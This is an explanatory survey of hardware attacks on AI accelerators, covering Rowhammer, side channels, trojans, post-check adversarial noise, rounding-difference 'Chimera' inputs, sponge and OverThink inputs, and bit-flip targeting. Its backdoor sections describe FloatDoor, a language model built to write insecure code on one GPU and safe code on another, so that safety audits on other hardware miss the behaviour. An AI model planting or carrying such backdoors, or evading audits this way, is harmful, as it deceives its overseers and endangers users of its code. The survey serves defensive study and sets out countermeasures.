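# Attacks on AI accelerator hardware and how they differ from software attacks on machine-learning models

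## AI accelerators and the kinds of attack on them

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Others include Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and the small AI chips in phones and cameras. During inference, which means running a trained model, the chip mostly multiplies incoming data by the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set during training.

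Much of the research on attacking neural networks assumes that the chip works as designed. The attacker alters an image or adds bad examples to the training data. A hardware attack instead exploits the physical device, so it can work even if the model's software has no flaws. The attacker changes numbers in memory, makes the circuits miscalculate, infers secrets from the chip's power use, or inserts a malicious circuit before the chip is sold.

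### One request, to the accelerator and back

When someone types a question to a chatbot, the question first reaches an ordinary computer, the host, whose central processor (CPU) turns the text into numbers. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a GPU program always begins on the CPU, which copies data into the GPU's own memory and then launches functions there called kernels. The data crosses an interconnect such as PCIe, the standard link between the parts of a server, or NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link.

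A server usually copies a model's weights into GPU memory once, when the service starts, and keeps them there for as long as it runs, according to *CloakLM*, a paper on protecting models from snooping (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). The GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model and never writes to them. This is efficient, but it also lets an attacker who can see the memory return later and read the parts they missed.

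This memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the cells need constant refreshing. In GDDR6, the type on many workstation cards, every row of cells is refreshed at least once every 32 milliseconds, according to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Datacentre chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, a stack of memory dies in the same package as the processor. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), the bandwidth of one stack rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has eight stacks. Both GDDR6 and HBM are off-chip memory, because they are on separate silicon from the circuits that do the arithmetic. The wires connecting the memory to the processor are the memory bus.

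The processor itself has a much smaller and faster memory. A GPU contains tens or hundreds of units that NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, each with its own registers and cache, and a larger cache that they all share. Google's TPU 8i, which Vahdat introduced in *Our eighth generation TPUs* in April 2026, has 384 megabytes of on-chip memory and 288 gigabytes of HBM, a ratio of 1 to 750. The weights of a large model therefore have to be stored off the chip and cross the bus repeatedly.

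How often they cross depends on the stage of the work. A language model first processes the whole question at once, a phase called prefill, and then produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, a phase called decode. During decode, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Any protection that slows memory therefore worsens an existing bottleneck. Decode also relies on the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results from earlier tokens. This cache is also held in GPU memory, and *CacheTrap* (2025) targets it instead of the weights.

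The multiplications run in parallel. A GPU kernel often starts millions of threads, which the multiprocessors run in groups of 32. A TPU arranges its arithmetic units in a grid, 256 by 256 in recent versions, and each unit passes its result to its neighbour, so the grid doesn't need to access memory during a matrix multiplication. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the host streams data into an infeed queue, the TPU moves it to HBM and computes, and the host collects the results from an outfeed queue. With either chip, the host then converts the numbers back into text.

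An accelerator's circuits need a steady voltage and a clock signal, which sets when each circuit must have its result ready. Circuits slow down when the voltage drops, and a circuit that is late passes on a wrong value, so anyone who can disturb the voltage or the clock can cause errors. The current that the chip draws also varies with the data it processes. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a review of attacks on inference accelerators and defences against them, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) stress that weaknesses like these are inherent in how the circuits work, so nobody can patch them as they would a software bug.

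Finally, firmware is the low-level software that runs on an accelerator's own control processors. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes one such processor, a small one inside the GPU that takes over start-up and management tasks from the driver on the CPU. It is active by default on all GPUs from the Turing generation onwards. The model's owner rarely has reason to look at the firmware.

Several kinds of chip serve as AI accelerators. A GPU is a fairly general processor that can run many kinds of parallel program. A TPU gives up most of that generality to specialize in multiplying matrices. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out FPGAs through the cloud much as they rent out GPUs (Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*). Edge chips run smaller models at low power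 inside a device, so an attacker may own one. Analog in-memory chips, a newer design, use the electrical properties of memory cells to multiply inside the cells, then convert the result to digital form.

### How a weight looks in memory

A common format for weights is FP16, a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign *s*, five hold an exponent *e* and ten hold a fraction *m*, and apart from a few special cases the value is

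(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

The weight 0.5 has *e* = 14 and *m* = 0. TPUs multiply in a related format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. They add the products in 32-bit numbers to limit rounding errors.

Quantisation means storing weights and intermediate values with fewer bits. In 8-bit integer quantisation, each weight becomes a whole number *q* between −128 and 127, and a group of weights shares a scale *c*, so the weight is roughly *c* × *q*. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, a natural choice for *c* is 0.5/127, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.2 then becomes 51, which stands for 0.2008, so the rounding error is small. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes in FP16 and 8 gigabytes as 8-bit integers.

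The number format affects how much an attacker can change a weight with a bit flip, which turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight of 0.5 changes it to 32,768, while no single flip in the 8-bit example can change a weight by much more than 0.5.

### Where software attacks end

The classic software-level attack is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input such as a photograph, *y* for its correct label, and *L* for the loss, the measure of error that training tries to make small. The attacker looks for a perturbation *δ* that makes the loss large:

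maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The bound *ε* keeps the change inconspicuous, for example by limiting each pixel to a change of a few brightness levels. An attacker with white-box access, who knows the model's architecture and weights, can calculate which direction of change raises the loss fastest. An attacker with only black-box access has to work from the model's outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that the same perturbation causes errors in both.

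In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns something false or learns a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In model extraction, an attacker sends a deployed model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. *SecureInfer* (2025) aims to block this threat, among others, for language models on phones and other devices.

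All of these are software-level attacks because they would succeed even on a chip that met its specification exactly and leaked no other information. A hardware-level attack needs the chip to depart from its specification or leak information. Rahaman, Paria and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, treating hardware attacks as those that exploit physical effects and the chip's internal organisation.

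By this test, Rowhammer is a hardware-level attack, even though it needs only a program that reads memory very fast and no physical access to the machine. It flips bits in memory by repeatedly activating physically nearby rows, which works only if the memory cells fail to hold their contents. An intruder who gains administrator rights on the host and copies the weights from there has not exploited a weakness in the accelerator. Lee and colleagues treat this as a separate layer of vulnerability, and a serious one, since such an intruder may not need the more sophisticated attacks.

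Radiation and ageing can also flip bits in a chip without any attacker involved. Gnad and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is protection against unintended faults, from security, which is protection against deliberate ones. A flipped memory cell looks the same in either case, but an attacker chooses which cell to flip.

### Four positions for an attacker

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. For accelerators, reach does most of the sorting.

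A remote user who can only send requests to a model and read its answers is mostly limited to software-level attacks. Lee and colleagues list hardware attacks that researchers have carried out remotely, using a software interface meant for power monitoring, resources shared by several programs, or a measuring circuit placed on the same rented FPGA as the victim's circuit. These attacks are remote in that the attacker was never physically near the machine, but each requires some foothold on it, which a person typing prompts into a chatbot does not have.

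A co-tenant is another customer whose programs run on the same physical hardware. Lin and colleagues assume a co-tenant with no special privileges who runs kernels on a GPU that several customers use in turn and tries to corrupt another customer's data. They also consider an unprivileged process on a single-customer machine that tries to gain full administrator control. Jain and colleagues add the case of a GPU that belongs to a different customer but is connected to the same high-speed fabric, and could potentially access the memory of other GPUs on it. How many real deployments are exposed to co-tenants depends on the cloud operator. A customer who rents entire machines doesn't share the GPUs, but may still share the network and the fabric with other customers.

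Physical access makes far more attacks possible. The attacker may be a datacentre technician, a thief, or the lawful owner of a device containing an edge chip, and can attach a probe to the PCIe link, measure the power supply, or aim a laser at the silicon. The owner of an edge device also has time, and can buy a second, nominally identical one to practise on. Lee and colleagues point out that attackers use such a second device to train a neural network to recognise secrets in power measurements.

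A supplier can also tamper with an accelerator before the customer receives it. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), a malicious supplier receives the model's weights to prepare the product and can modify both the weights and the chip before delivery. The supplier splits a backdoor between the two to evade inspection of both the model and the hardware. This scenario is less plausible for a company that installs its own models on standard GPUs than for one that buys a finished device with the model already on it. Attacks can also originate outside the chip factory. The attack in *FINN-Tro* (2026) enters through the automatic tools that translate a trained network into an FPGA design, and it leaves the network itself unchanged.

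An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their access to the hardware. A co-tenant may have a complete copy of the victim's model if the victim downloaded it from a public site, while a technician with an oscilloscope may not know what kind of network the chip is running.

### Three places to attack, and what is at stake

Lee and colleagues divide hardware attacks by how much of the system its owner can still trust. In the mildest case, the accelerator chip is safe and only the off-chip main memory and bus are exposed. DRAM keeps its contents briefly after losing power, and for longer when cold, so an attacker can remove it and read it in another machine. An attacker can also flip bits with electromagnetic pulses, lasers or Rowhammer. A probe on the bus lets an attacker observe and alter the traffic, and even the memory addresses reveal information.

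High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shares a package with the processor, which leaves no exposed bus to tap, and Lee and colleagues report that some GPU threat models therefore count it as trusted. Jain and colleagues report that HBM is unencrypted even on NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, a mode meant to keep data safe from the machine's operator. The hardware controls who may read the memory, but a successful probe or a firmware bypass would expose the weights in plain form. Rowhammer tests give only limited evidence that HBM is more resistant to bit flips. *GPUHammer* (2025) produced bit flips on an A6000 card with GDDR6 and none on an A100 with HBM2e, but it also produced none on an RTX 3080 with GDDR6, so the type of memory cannot be the whole explanation.

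In the next category, the attacker can access the on-chip structures. Such an attacker can exploit side channels, which are unintended sources of information about a computation, such as power use, timing or electromagnetic radiation. They can also inject faults through the voltage or the clock, or use invasive methods such as opening the package to probe the wires, or stripping the chip layer by layer and photographing it. Electromagnetic leaks are easier to pick up from analog in-memory chips because their memory cells form a regular pattern.

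A hardware trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture, so the owner cannot assume that the chip matches its design. A trojan generally has a trigger, which is a rare event that activates it, and a payload, which is the harm it then does. Because the trigger is rare, the trojan can pass factory testing undetected.

Attacks on accelerators can harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three usual categories in computer security. Confidentiality covers the model's architecture and weights, which may have cost a great deal to produce, and the users' inputs, which in a medical application are health records. Integrity means that the weights, inputs and calculation are uncorrupted, so the model gives the answer it should. Availability means that the answer comes when someone needs it, which for a self-driving car is immediately. Memory faults can also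 threaten availability. Lin and colleagues caused errors that left a GPU unusable until it was reset.

One method of attack can cause several kinds of harm. Fault injection can compromise the integrity of a chip's outputs, but it can also expose a model's weights. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which the attacker works out the weights by comparing the chip's outputs with and without a fault. A trojan can leak data, falsify results or drain a battery, depending on its payload.

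Integrity matters especially during inference because an inference server never updates its weights, so a single successful corruption can affect every later request until somebody notices. During training, the weights change constantly and a corrupted one often recovers.

### Why a neural-network chip is an unusual target

Hardware security developed around general-purpose processors and around cryptographic chips, which guard a short secret key. Lee and colleagues name five features that distinguish neural-network accelerators and, in their view, mostly make them harder to attack. I would not give all five equal weight.

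AI accelerators have fixed control flow. A general-purpose processor takes different branches depending on the data, and its running time can reveal which branch it took. On some microcontrollers, even replacing negative values with zero takes a different time for different inputs. An accelerator does that step in a dedicated circuit with a constant number of cycles, so timing measurements reveal little beyond how long each layer took. But the chip also reads and writes memory in the same orderly pattern every time, so an attacker who monitors the memory bus can see where one layer ends and the next begins, and can deduce the model's architecture from that.

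Parallelism more clearly helps the defender. Many arithmetic units work at once on different inputs and weights, so a power measurement captures their combined consumption. This makes it hard to isolate a single multiplication, especially for an attacker who does not know the chip's internal schedule.

The amount of secret data also helps the defender, up to a point. A cryptographic key has 128 or 256 bits, while eight billion weights in FP16 take up 128 billion bits, a billion times the shorter key. An attacker who has to recover each weight from faint physical traces will probably give up, so many side-channel attacks target something smaller, such as the model's architecture or the category of a user's input. In a medical system, that category may be the diagnosis. Size is much less of an obstacle to an attacker who can copy memory in bulk. Jain and colleagues observe that common serving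 software stores weights in large contiguous blocks in a predictable order, and that this regularity is enough to reconstruct the model from the raw bytes.

The best-measured feature is tolerance of random errors. One wrong bit in a cryptographic key corrupts everything computed with that key, whereas a neural network usually still works with a little noise. Gnad and colleagues put GPUs in neutron beams and counted the silent errors, those that altered a network's output without crashing it. With memory error correction switched off, between 5.5 and 8 percent of these errors changed the classification or detection in five of the six networks. Tolerance varied, however, and in the sixth network, a large vision transformer, 37.3 percent did. These results cover only random errors, so they don't show how well a network would withstand an attacker who knows the model and can search for the few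 bits that do the most damage.

Finally, cryptographic chips mostly run published ciphers, so an attacker can compute what the chip should be doing and compare this with measurements. Neural networks, by contrast, vary in architecture, number format and the pattern of zeros among their weights, and a black-box attacker has to discover all of this before starting on the weights themselves. This protection comes more from the model's secrecy than from the chip, and it disappears when a company serves a model that anyone can download. The attacker then has no need to steal the weights, but has the white-box knowledge that the most precise fault attacks require.

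## Adversarial inputs and the hardware that processes them

An adversarial example usually works on any machine that runs the model, because the attacker has changed only the input. The hardware can still affect what such an input does. An attacker who controls the path to the accelerator can add the perturbation after the software has checked the image. Two chips can give different answers to the same input because they round differently. Some inputs also take far more time or energy to process than others. Most of these attacks work on chips that meet their specification, so strictly speaking they are software-level attacks, but they depend on hardware details that model developers rarely test.

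### Noise added after the check

Most adversarial perturbations are made for one image, but a universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of noise *v* that changes a model *f*'s answer on most images, so that *f*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for most *x*. The attacker builds it up over a large sample of images. A pattern made for one image classifier often works on others, so the attacker needs to know little more than that the victim's model classifies images.

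Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, assume that the camera and the image it produces are clean. The noise enters later, in memory, just before the accelerator performs the first convolution, the operation that slides a small grid of weights (a filter) across the image. Adding the noise on the CPU would take 150,528 additions for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which might attract attention. The attack avoids this because convolution is linear. For a filter *F*, an image *I* and noise *n*,

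*F* ∗ (*I* + *n*) = *F* ∗ *I* + *F* ∗ *n*

The attacker places rows of noise between the rows of the image and adjusts the convolution to match. The accelerator then computes the image and noise terms and adds them, giving the same result as if the noise had been in the photograph. The memory never holds an ordinary noisy image for a detector to inspect.

The attacker must first compromise the system, either with malware that has administrator rights and alters the convolution code or with a malicious circuit that does the equivalent work. The noise pattern takes up only about 74 kilobytes, because the noise is faint enough to store in four bits per value.

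Sadi and colleagues tested one noise pattern, limited to 5 percent of the images' maximum brightness, on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The pattern changed the predicted label of 90.8 percent of images on AlexNet, 88.9 percent on VGG-16, 85.3 percent on GoogleNet and 84.2 percent on ResNet-50. Some original predictions were already wrong, so not every changed label was a new error. But ResNet-50 kept its original label on only 15.8 percent of images, so its accuracy could stay well above that only if the noise corrected many mistakes. Random noise of the same strength barely affected accuracy.

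The researchers measured these percentages in ordinary software by adding the noise directly to the images. They demonstrated the row-by-row method separately, on a simulated processor and accelerator. The algebra connects the two, but nobody measured the whole attack on a physical chip.

The method needs no knowledge of the model and leaves the weights unchanged, so checking the weights would not reveal the attack. An intruder with administrator rights could also take the more direct route of overwriting the model's answer. The method doubles the number of multiplications in the first layer, but Sadi and colleagues argue that this would not raise an alarm, because modern accelerators skip multiplications by zero and the count already varies from image to image.

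Detectors that examine the image at its source miss this noise because it is added later. Some also look for a small suspicious patch, whereas this noise covers the whole image. Verifying the code that prepares data for the accelerator is a more direct countermeasure, though it would not reveal a malicious circuit.

### Why two chips can disagree

Accelerators can also process the same data differently without any tampering, because computers store most numbers only approximately. FP16 has ten fraction bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2,048 but only the even ones from there to 4,096. The sum 2,048 + 1 falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule for ties rounds it back to 2,048. The order of addition therefore matters:

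(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

A matrix multiplication consists of many long sums. To compute them quickly, a chip splits them into blocks and adds the blocks in parallel, and the best way to split them depends on the chip's caches and arithmetic units. BLAS, the standard interface for this kind of arithmetic, deliberately does not specify the order of the additions. The order can vary even on one machine, because machine-learning frameworks often time several routines just before inference and use the fastest, as *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains.

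Adding in 32-bit numbers makes the errors much smaller but does not remove them. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two NVIDIA GPUs add up 10,000 squares of 0.01, which should total exactly 1. The A100 produced 0.99999994 and the H100 0.99999905.

Such a difference matters only when a decision is very close. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Suppose the score for "cat" is the FP16 sum of 2,048 and four ones, and the score for "dog" is 2,050. A chip that adds the ones to 2,048 one at a time gets 2,048 for "cat" and outputs "dog". A chip that adds the ones together first gets 2,052 and outputs "cat". If the score for "dog" were 1,900, both chips would output "cat". *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, that numerical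 differences are harmless while the leading class is well ahead.

Language models have more chances for a close decision because they choose a token hundreds of times in one answer, and each choice affects all the later ones. According to *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), even a short question can produce diverging outputs on different systems.

### Images that split two systems

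Switching the mathematics library that does a model's arithmetic rarely changes how the model classifies an image, but an attacker can search for images where it does. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* and call such images Chimera examples. The attacker has white-box access to the model and can run it on both libraries. The search moves an image towards the boundary between two classes, then pulls it towards one class according to the first library and towards the other according to the second. The result must still be a valid image with 8 bits per colour value, so the attacker cannot change a pixel by a billionth.

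The researchers tested six libraries, five for CPUs and one for NVIDIA GPUs, on FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. The table gives the range of success rates across pairs of libraries.

| Libraries compared | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CPU libraries | 16–22% | 9–18% | 27–44% |
| One CPU library and the GPU library | 17–24% | 95–96% | 100% |

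Möller and colleagues attribute the jump to convolutions. The CPU libraries appeared to share one convolution routine, while the GPU used its own, and the FMNIST model contained no convolutions. The GPU comparisons changed both the chip and the software, so they do not isolate the effect of the chip.

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, did not reduce the attack's success rate enough. It moves the boundary between classes, but the two libraries still classify inputs differently in a thin region along the new boundary. Adding a tiny amount of noise to each input, calculated from the input and a secret key, worked better. The same image always receives the same noise, so the model's answers stay repeatable, but an attacker without the key cannot adjust an input precisely enough to place it in that region. The success rate fell to zero in two of the three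 settings tested and to 0.69 percent in the third, with no loss of accuracy.

### Backdoors that a chip activates

An attacker who supplies the model can move its decision boundary close to a chosen image, which is easier than altering the image to reach the boundary. Möller and colleagues use this method in their 2026 work, in which the victim downloads a model and runs it on different GPUs in development and production. The attacker chooses one image in advance and adjusts the weights until two classes are almost tied for it. They then try many tiny variations of the model, such as reordering its weights in a way that would make no difference in exact arithmetic, until the two GPUs disagree. The development machine then classifies the image correctly while the production machine misclassifies it, which would confuse anyone investigating the error.

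The tests covered three image classifiers and five configurations of NVIDIA GPUs, so differences between manufacturers' software did not affect the results. The attack succeeded at least 94 percent of the time on all but one combination of GPUs and model. The exception paired an A100 with a virtual partition of an A100, and the two computed identical bits for that model. The altered models kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance. Making one GPU give a wrong answer while all the others gave the right one was harder, with success rates from 64 to 99 percent. Each backdoor affects very few inputs. In one model, success stayed above 50 percent for up to four chosen images, and larger sets made the attack ineffective.

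In the vision transformer, most of the difference between A100 and H100 results came from the first layer, but in the other two models it accumulated across many layers. Replacing one routine would therefore not be a general fix.

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction to chosen inputs. Their language-model backdoor depends only on the platform that runs the model. It does not need the user to quantise, compile or fine-tune the model, unlike related earlier backdoors, which stayed dormant until one of those steps. One set of weight changes amplifies the small numerical differences between platforms into a clear internal signal, and another set makes the model's behaviour depend on that signal. Anyone who serves the finished model sees an ordinary weights file and an unchanged architecture.

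In the simpler demonstration, the model began each answer with an invisible character that identified the platform. The character was correct in an average of 92 to 99 percent of answers, depending on the set of platforms. The five sets included NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and server CPUs. Accuracy was lowest for the H100 and H200, which are closely related chips.

In the other, more dangerous demonstration, Loose and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight model to write insecure code on an A100 and safe code on an H200. On deliberately difficult programming tasks, it wrote vulnerable code 49.0 percent of the time on the A100 and 15.7 percent on the H200. The comparison model, with the amplified signal but no instructions to misuse it, did so 11.8 percent of the time. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. A safety audit on an H200 would therefore reveal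 little about how this model behaves on an A100.

The attacker must know which platform the victim will use and have access to one like it. The researchers also ran their models on one request at a time, while busy servers process requests in batches, which changes the order of addition. How much protection batching gives is unclear. When Möller and colleagues varied the batch size for their image classifiers, some backdoors still worked almost every time, while others almost never did.

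Changing the model slightly is a more dependable defence. For the image classifiers, one further training step on clean data cut the success rate to 5.98 percent or less. For the language model, removing the smallest tenth of the weights cut the share of prompts on which both platforms gave their assigned character from 100 percent to below 1 percent, with almost no effect on the benchmarks. Loose and colleagues tested such defences only on the version with invisible characters, and warn that an attacker who expected these defences might get around them.

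Switching numerical precision can disrupt a backdoor built for other settings, but high precision is not in itself a defence. Running the language model entirely in 32-bit arithmetic destroyed its backdoor, yet the image backdoors worked well in 32-bit arithmetic, probably because the attacker had prepared only the image models for that precision. An operator can also repeat the safety tests on the exact hardware and settings that will serve users. This would expose the insecure code in *FloatDoor*, but probably not a backdoor tied to a single image that the tester has never seen.

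Rounding differences can also break mathematical guarantees of robustness, a problem for the later discussion of software defences.

### From full precision to quantised models

Quantisation changes the numbers far more than a different order of addition does, but it gives a phone or a sensor only limited protection from adversarial examples made on a larger computer. An ordinary adversarial example usually lies well past the boundary between classes and does not depend on exact rounding, so it often remains on the wrong side when quantisation moves the boundary a little.

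Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing TinyML Security*, tested whether attacks prepared on a PC with a GPU would work on a Raspberry Pi and an ESP32 microcontroller with 520 kilobytes of memory. The attacker queried a model that recognised handwritten digits with 99.3 percent accuracy and trained a substitute that reached 90 percent. The researchers concluded that attacks prepared on the PC also worked against the models on both devices. A company that distributes one model in several formats therefore cannot assume that attacks developed against a larger version will fail against the small one.

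Coarsely rounding a classifier's inputs erases many of the smallest adversarial changes, but a slightly stronger attack overcomes most of the benefit. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, made white-box adversarial images for a full-precision CIFAR-10 classifier, then reduced its inputs to 4 bits without the attacker's knowledge. When the attacker could change each colour value by one brightness level out of 255, accuracy was 19.64 percent at full precision and 55.29 percent with 4-bit inputs. With two levels, accuracy fell to 0.51 percent at full precision and 14.94 percent with 4-bit inputs.

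This experiment rounded the inputs but not the weights. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) included a digital accelerator with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values. The accelerator resisted attacks better than the same trained network in floating point, even when the attacker built the attack for the quantised version. That comparison tested robustness to new attacks, not how well existing adversarial examples transfer. Neither experiment supports relying on quantisation as a defence, because its errors are the same every time and an attacker who knows the format can plan for them.

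### Whether analog chips resist attack

Analog in-memory chips introduce errors that are harder to predict. They store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through it. The cells sit in a grid called a crossbar. If the chip applies a voltage *V*ᵢ to each row *i*, and the cell in row *i* and column *j* has conductance *G*ᵢⱼ, the current out of the column is

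*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ*G*ᵢⱼ

The circuit performs the multiplications and the sum physically. But its wires have resistance, its cells never hold exactly the intended conductance, and the readings fluctuate. An attacker who calculates a perturbation from the ideal weights is therefore targeting a slightly different network from the one the hardware runs.

Early evidence came from simulation. *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2020) reported that crossbar imperfections raised robustness by more than 10 to 20 percent. Roy and colleagues went further by letting the attacker adapt. The table shows how often their most distorted simulated crossbar still classified CIFAR-10 images correctly.

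| Attack | Digital chip | Analog, attacker unaware | Analog, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44% | 88.34% | – |
| White-box, 1 brightness level | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| White-box, 2 brightness levels | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| Black-box, 4 brightness levels | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

The analog hardware helps about as much against an unaware attacker as 4-bit inputs did, and it lowers ordinary accuracy by about four percentage points. The benefit mostly disappears once the attacker can run the model on a matching crossbar. Under black-box attacks, which rely on substitute models, the analog version does much worse than the digital one.

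That last result may have more to do with the substitutes than with analog chips. The same adapted images also reduced accuracy to 1.95 percent on the least distorted crossbar, which behaves almost like digital hardware. Outputs from the noisy crossbar may have been better data for training the attacker's substitutes.

Adapting an attack to the wrong hardware can make it less effective than not adapting it at all. White-box adversarial images prepared for the most distorted crossbar left the least distorted one with 43.45 percent accuracy, while images prepared for an ordinary digital chip cut its accuracy to 17.56 percent. Variation between chips could therefore hinder an attacker who owns a similar device but not the target itself.

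Lammie and colleagues at IBM then tested a physical chip that stores weights in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance depends on its structure. The chip classified 84.31 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, about four points below the floating-point network. Of the three attacks the researchers used, one changes a single pixel, and two do not calculate how the loss responds to each change. The analog chip resisted all three better than the digital alternatives.

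In those tests the attacker worked from a computer model of the chip, so the researchers also gave the attacker full access to the chip itself, including measurements of its internal signals. The attacks became more effective but still succeeded less often than comparable attacks on the digital accelerator. This result is better evidence for analog robustness than the simulations, though it comes from one chip and a small image task. The chip was too small to run a language model with about 125 million weights, so that model was tested only in simulation.

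Lammie and colleagues found that the protection noise gave depended most on its strength and type. Noise added to a column's output gave more protection than noise in the weights, even when both reduced ordinary accuracy by the same amount. Whether the noise was fixed when the chip was programmed or changed on every run made no clear difference to the average result.

Engineers often add simulated hardware errors while training a network for an analog chip, so that the network will tolerate real ones. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024) found in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* that this also helps against adversarial inputs, and the IBM tests showed the same effect. A digital chip running the same trained network can therefore get part of the apparent advantage of analog hardware.

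The protection may also shrink over time. Noise reduces accuracy, so chip designers want less of it, and Lammie and colleagues expect robustness to fall as noise decreases. A designer could deliberately add noise back, but would lose accuracy in exchange for a defence that an adapted attack weakens.

### Inputs that waste energy and time

An attacker may design an input to make a model use as much energy or time as possible rather than give a wrong answer. Such inputs threaten availability, and Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues named them sponge examples in *Sponge Examples* (2021).

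Many networks replace negative intermediate values with zero, and an accelerator can save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, since the result is always zero. An attacker can raise energy use by searching for an input that produces few zeros. The search resembles the one for an adversarial example, except that it tries to increase the number of nonzero intermediate values instead of the loss.

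The possible damage has a limit. If a chip normally skips a fraction *s* of its multiplications, an input that prevented all skipping would increase the number of multiplications by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*)

If the chip normally skips half of its operations, an attack can at most double its work. Real inputs fall well short of this because the attacker can't control which weights are zero. For image classifiers, Shumailov and colleagues increased energy use by only a few percent. That could matter to a small device with no spare battery or cooling capacity, but it is very unlikely to shut down a datacentre.

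Language models are much more exposed, because the amount of work depends on the length of the text in tokens. A familiar word may be a single token, while an odd string of the same length can break into many. The model also keeps generating until it produces a token that ends the answer, so an input that delays this token can multiply the work. Shumailov and colleagues increased energy consumption by factors of 10 to 200 across their attacks, with the largest effects on language tasks. In a test of Microsoft's Azure translation service, they raised the response time from about one millisecond to six seconds.

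Models that reason at length before answering have made this easier. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues hid decoy puzzles in text that a model would consult while answering someone else's question. The model spent tokens on the puzzle but still gave a suitable answer, so little besides the delay would make the user suspicious. The attack slowed responses by up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another. The attacker needs only a web page that the model might read, not access to the model or the account that pays for it.

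The extra tokens add to the memory traffic that already slows decode. For a model with eight billion weights in FP16, generating a thousand unnecessary tokens for a single user means reading about 16 terabytes of weights. A server can share each read among several users by processing their requests together. But the key-value cache grows with the length of the answer and takes up memory that other requests could use.

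Operators can limit the tokens, time or energy that one request may use. This caps the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the limit must allow long legitimate tasks and an attacker can use everything up to it. Charging by the token discourages users from sending sponge examples, but in the *OverThink* attack the victim pays for the tokens. For devices that must respond on time, Shumailov and colleagues recommend planning for the worst case instead of the average, which means buying a larger battery, more cooling or a faster chip than ordinary inputs need.

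## Finding the bits that damage a model most

An attacker who can flip bits in memory, using a method such as Rowhammer or a laser, has good reason to target the weights, because one changed weight can affect every later answer. But a large model has billions of bits, and for most of them, flipping a single bit does almost nothing. Much of the research on bit-flip attacks is about finding the few bits that do serious damage when flipped.

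### Why a random flip usually does little

The effect of a flip depends on the number format and on the bit's place in the number. In the earlier FP16 example, the weight 0.5 has the exponent 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes

2^(30 − 15) = 2^15 = 32,768

Flipping the top exponent bit of a half-precision (16-bit) weight multiplies most values below 1 by 65,536, and one such weight can outweigh all the other terms in the sums that include it. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 only to about 0.5005.

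Eight-bit integers have no exponent. In the usual format, two's complement, the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 3 is 00000011. Flipping the top bit, which acts as the sign, gives 10000011:

−128 + 2 + 1 = −125

With the scale of 0.5/127 from the earlier example, the weight goes from about 0.012 to −0.49. That is a large change for one weight, but the result is no larger in magnitude than weights the layer already contains. Most flips have a smaller effect, and flipping any one of the five lowest of the eight bits changes the integer by 16 or less.

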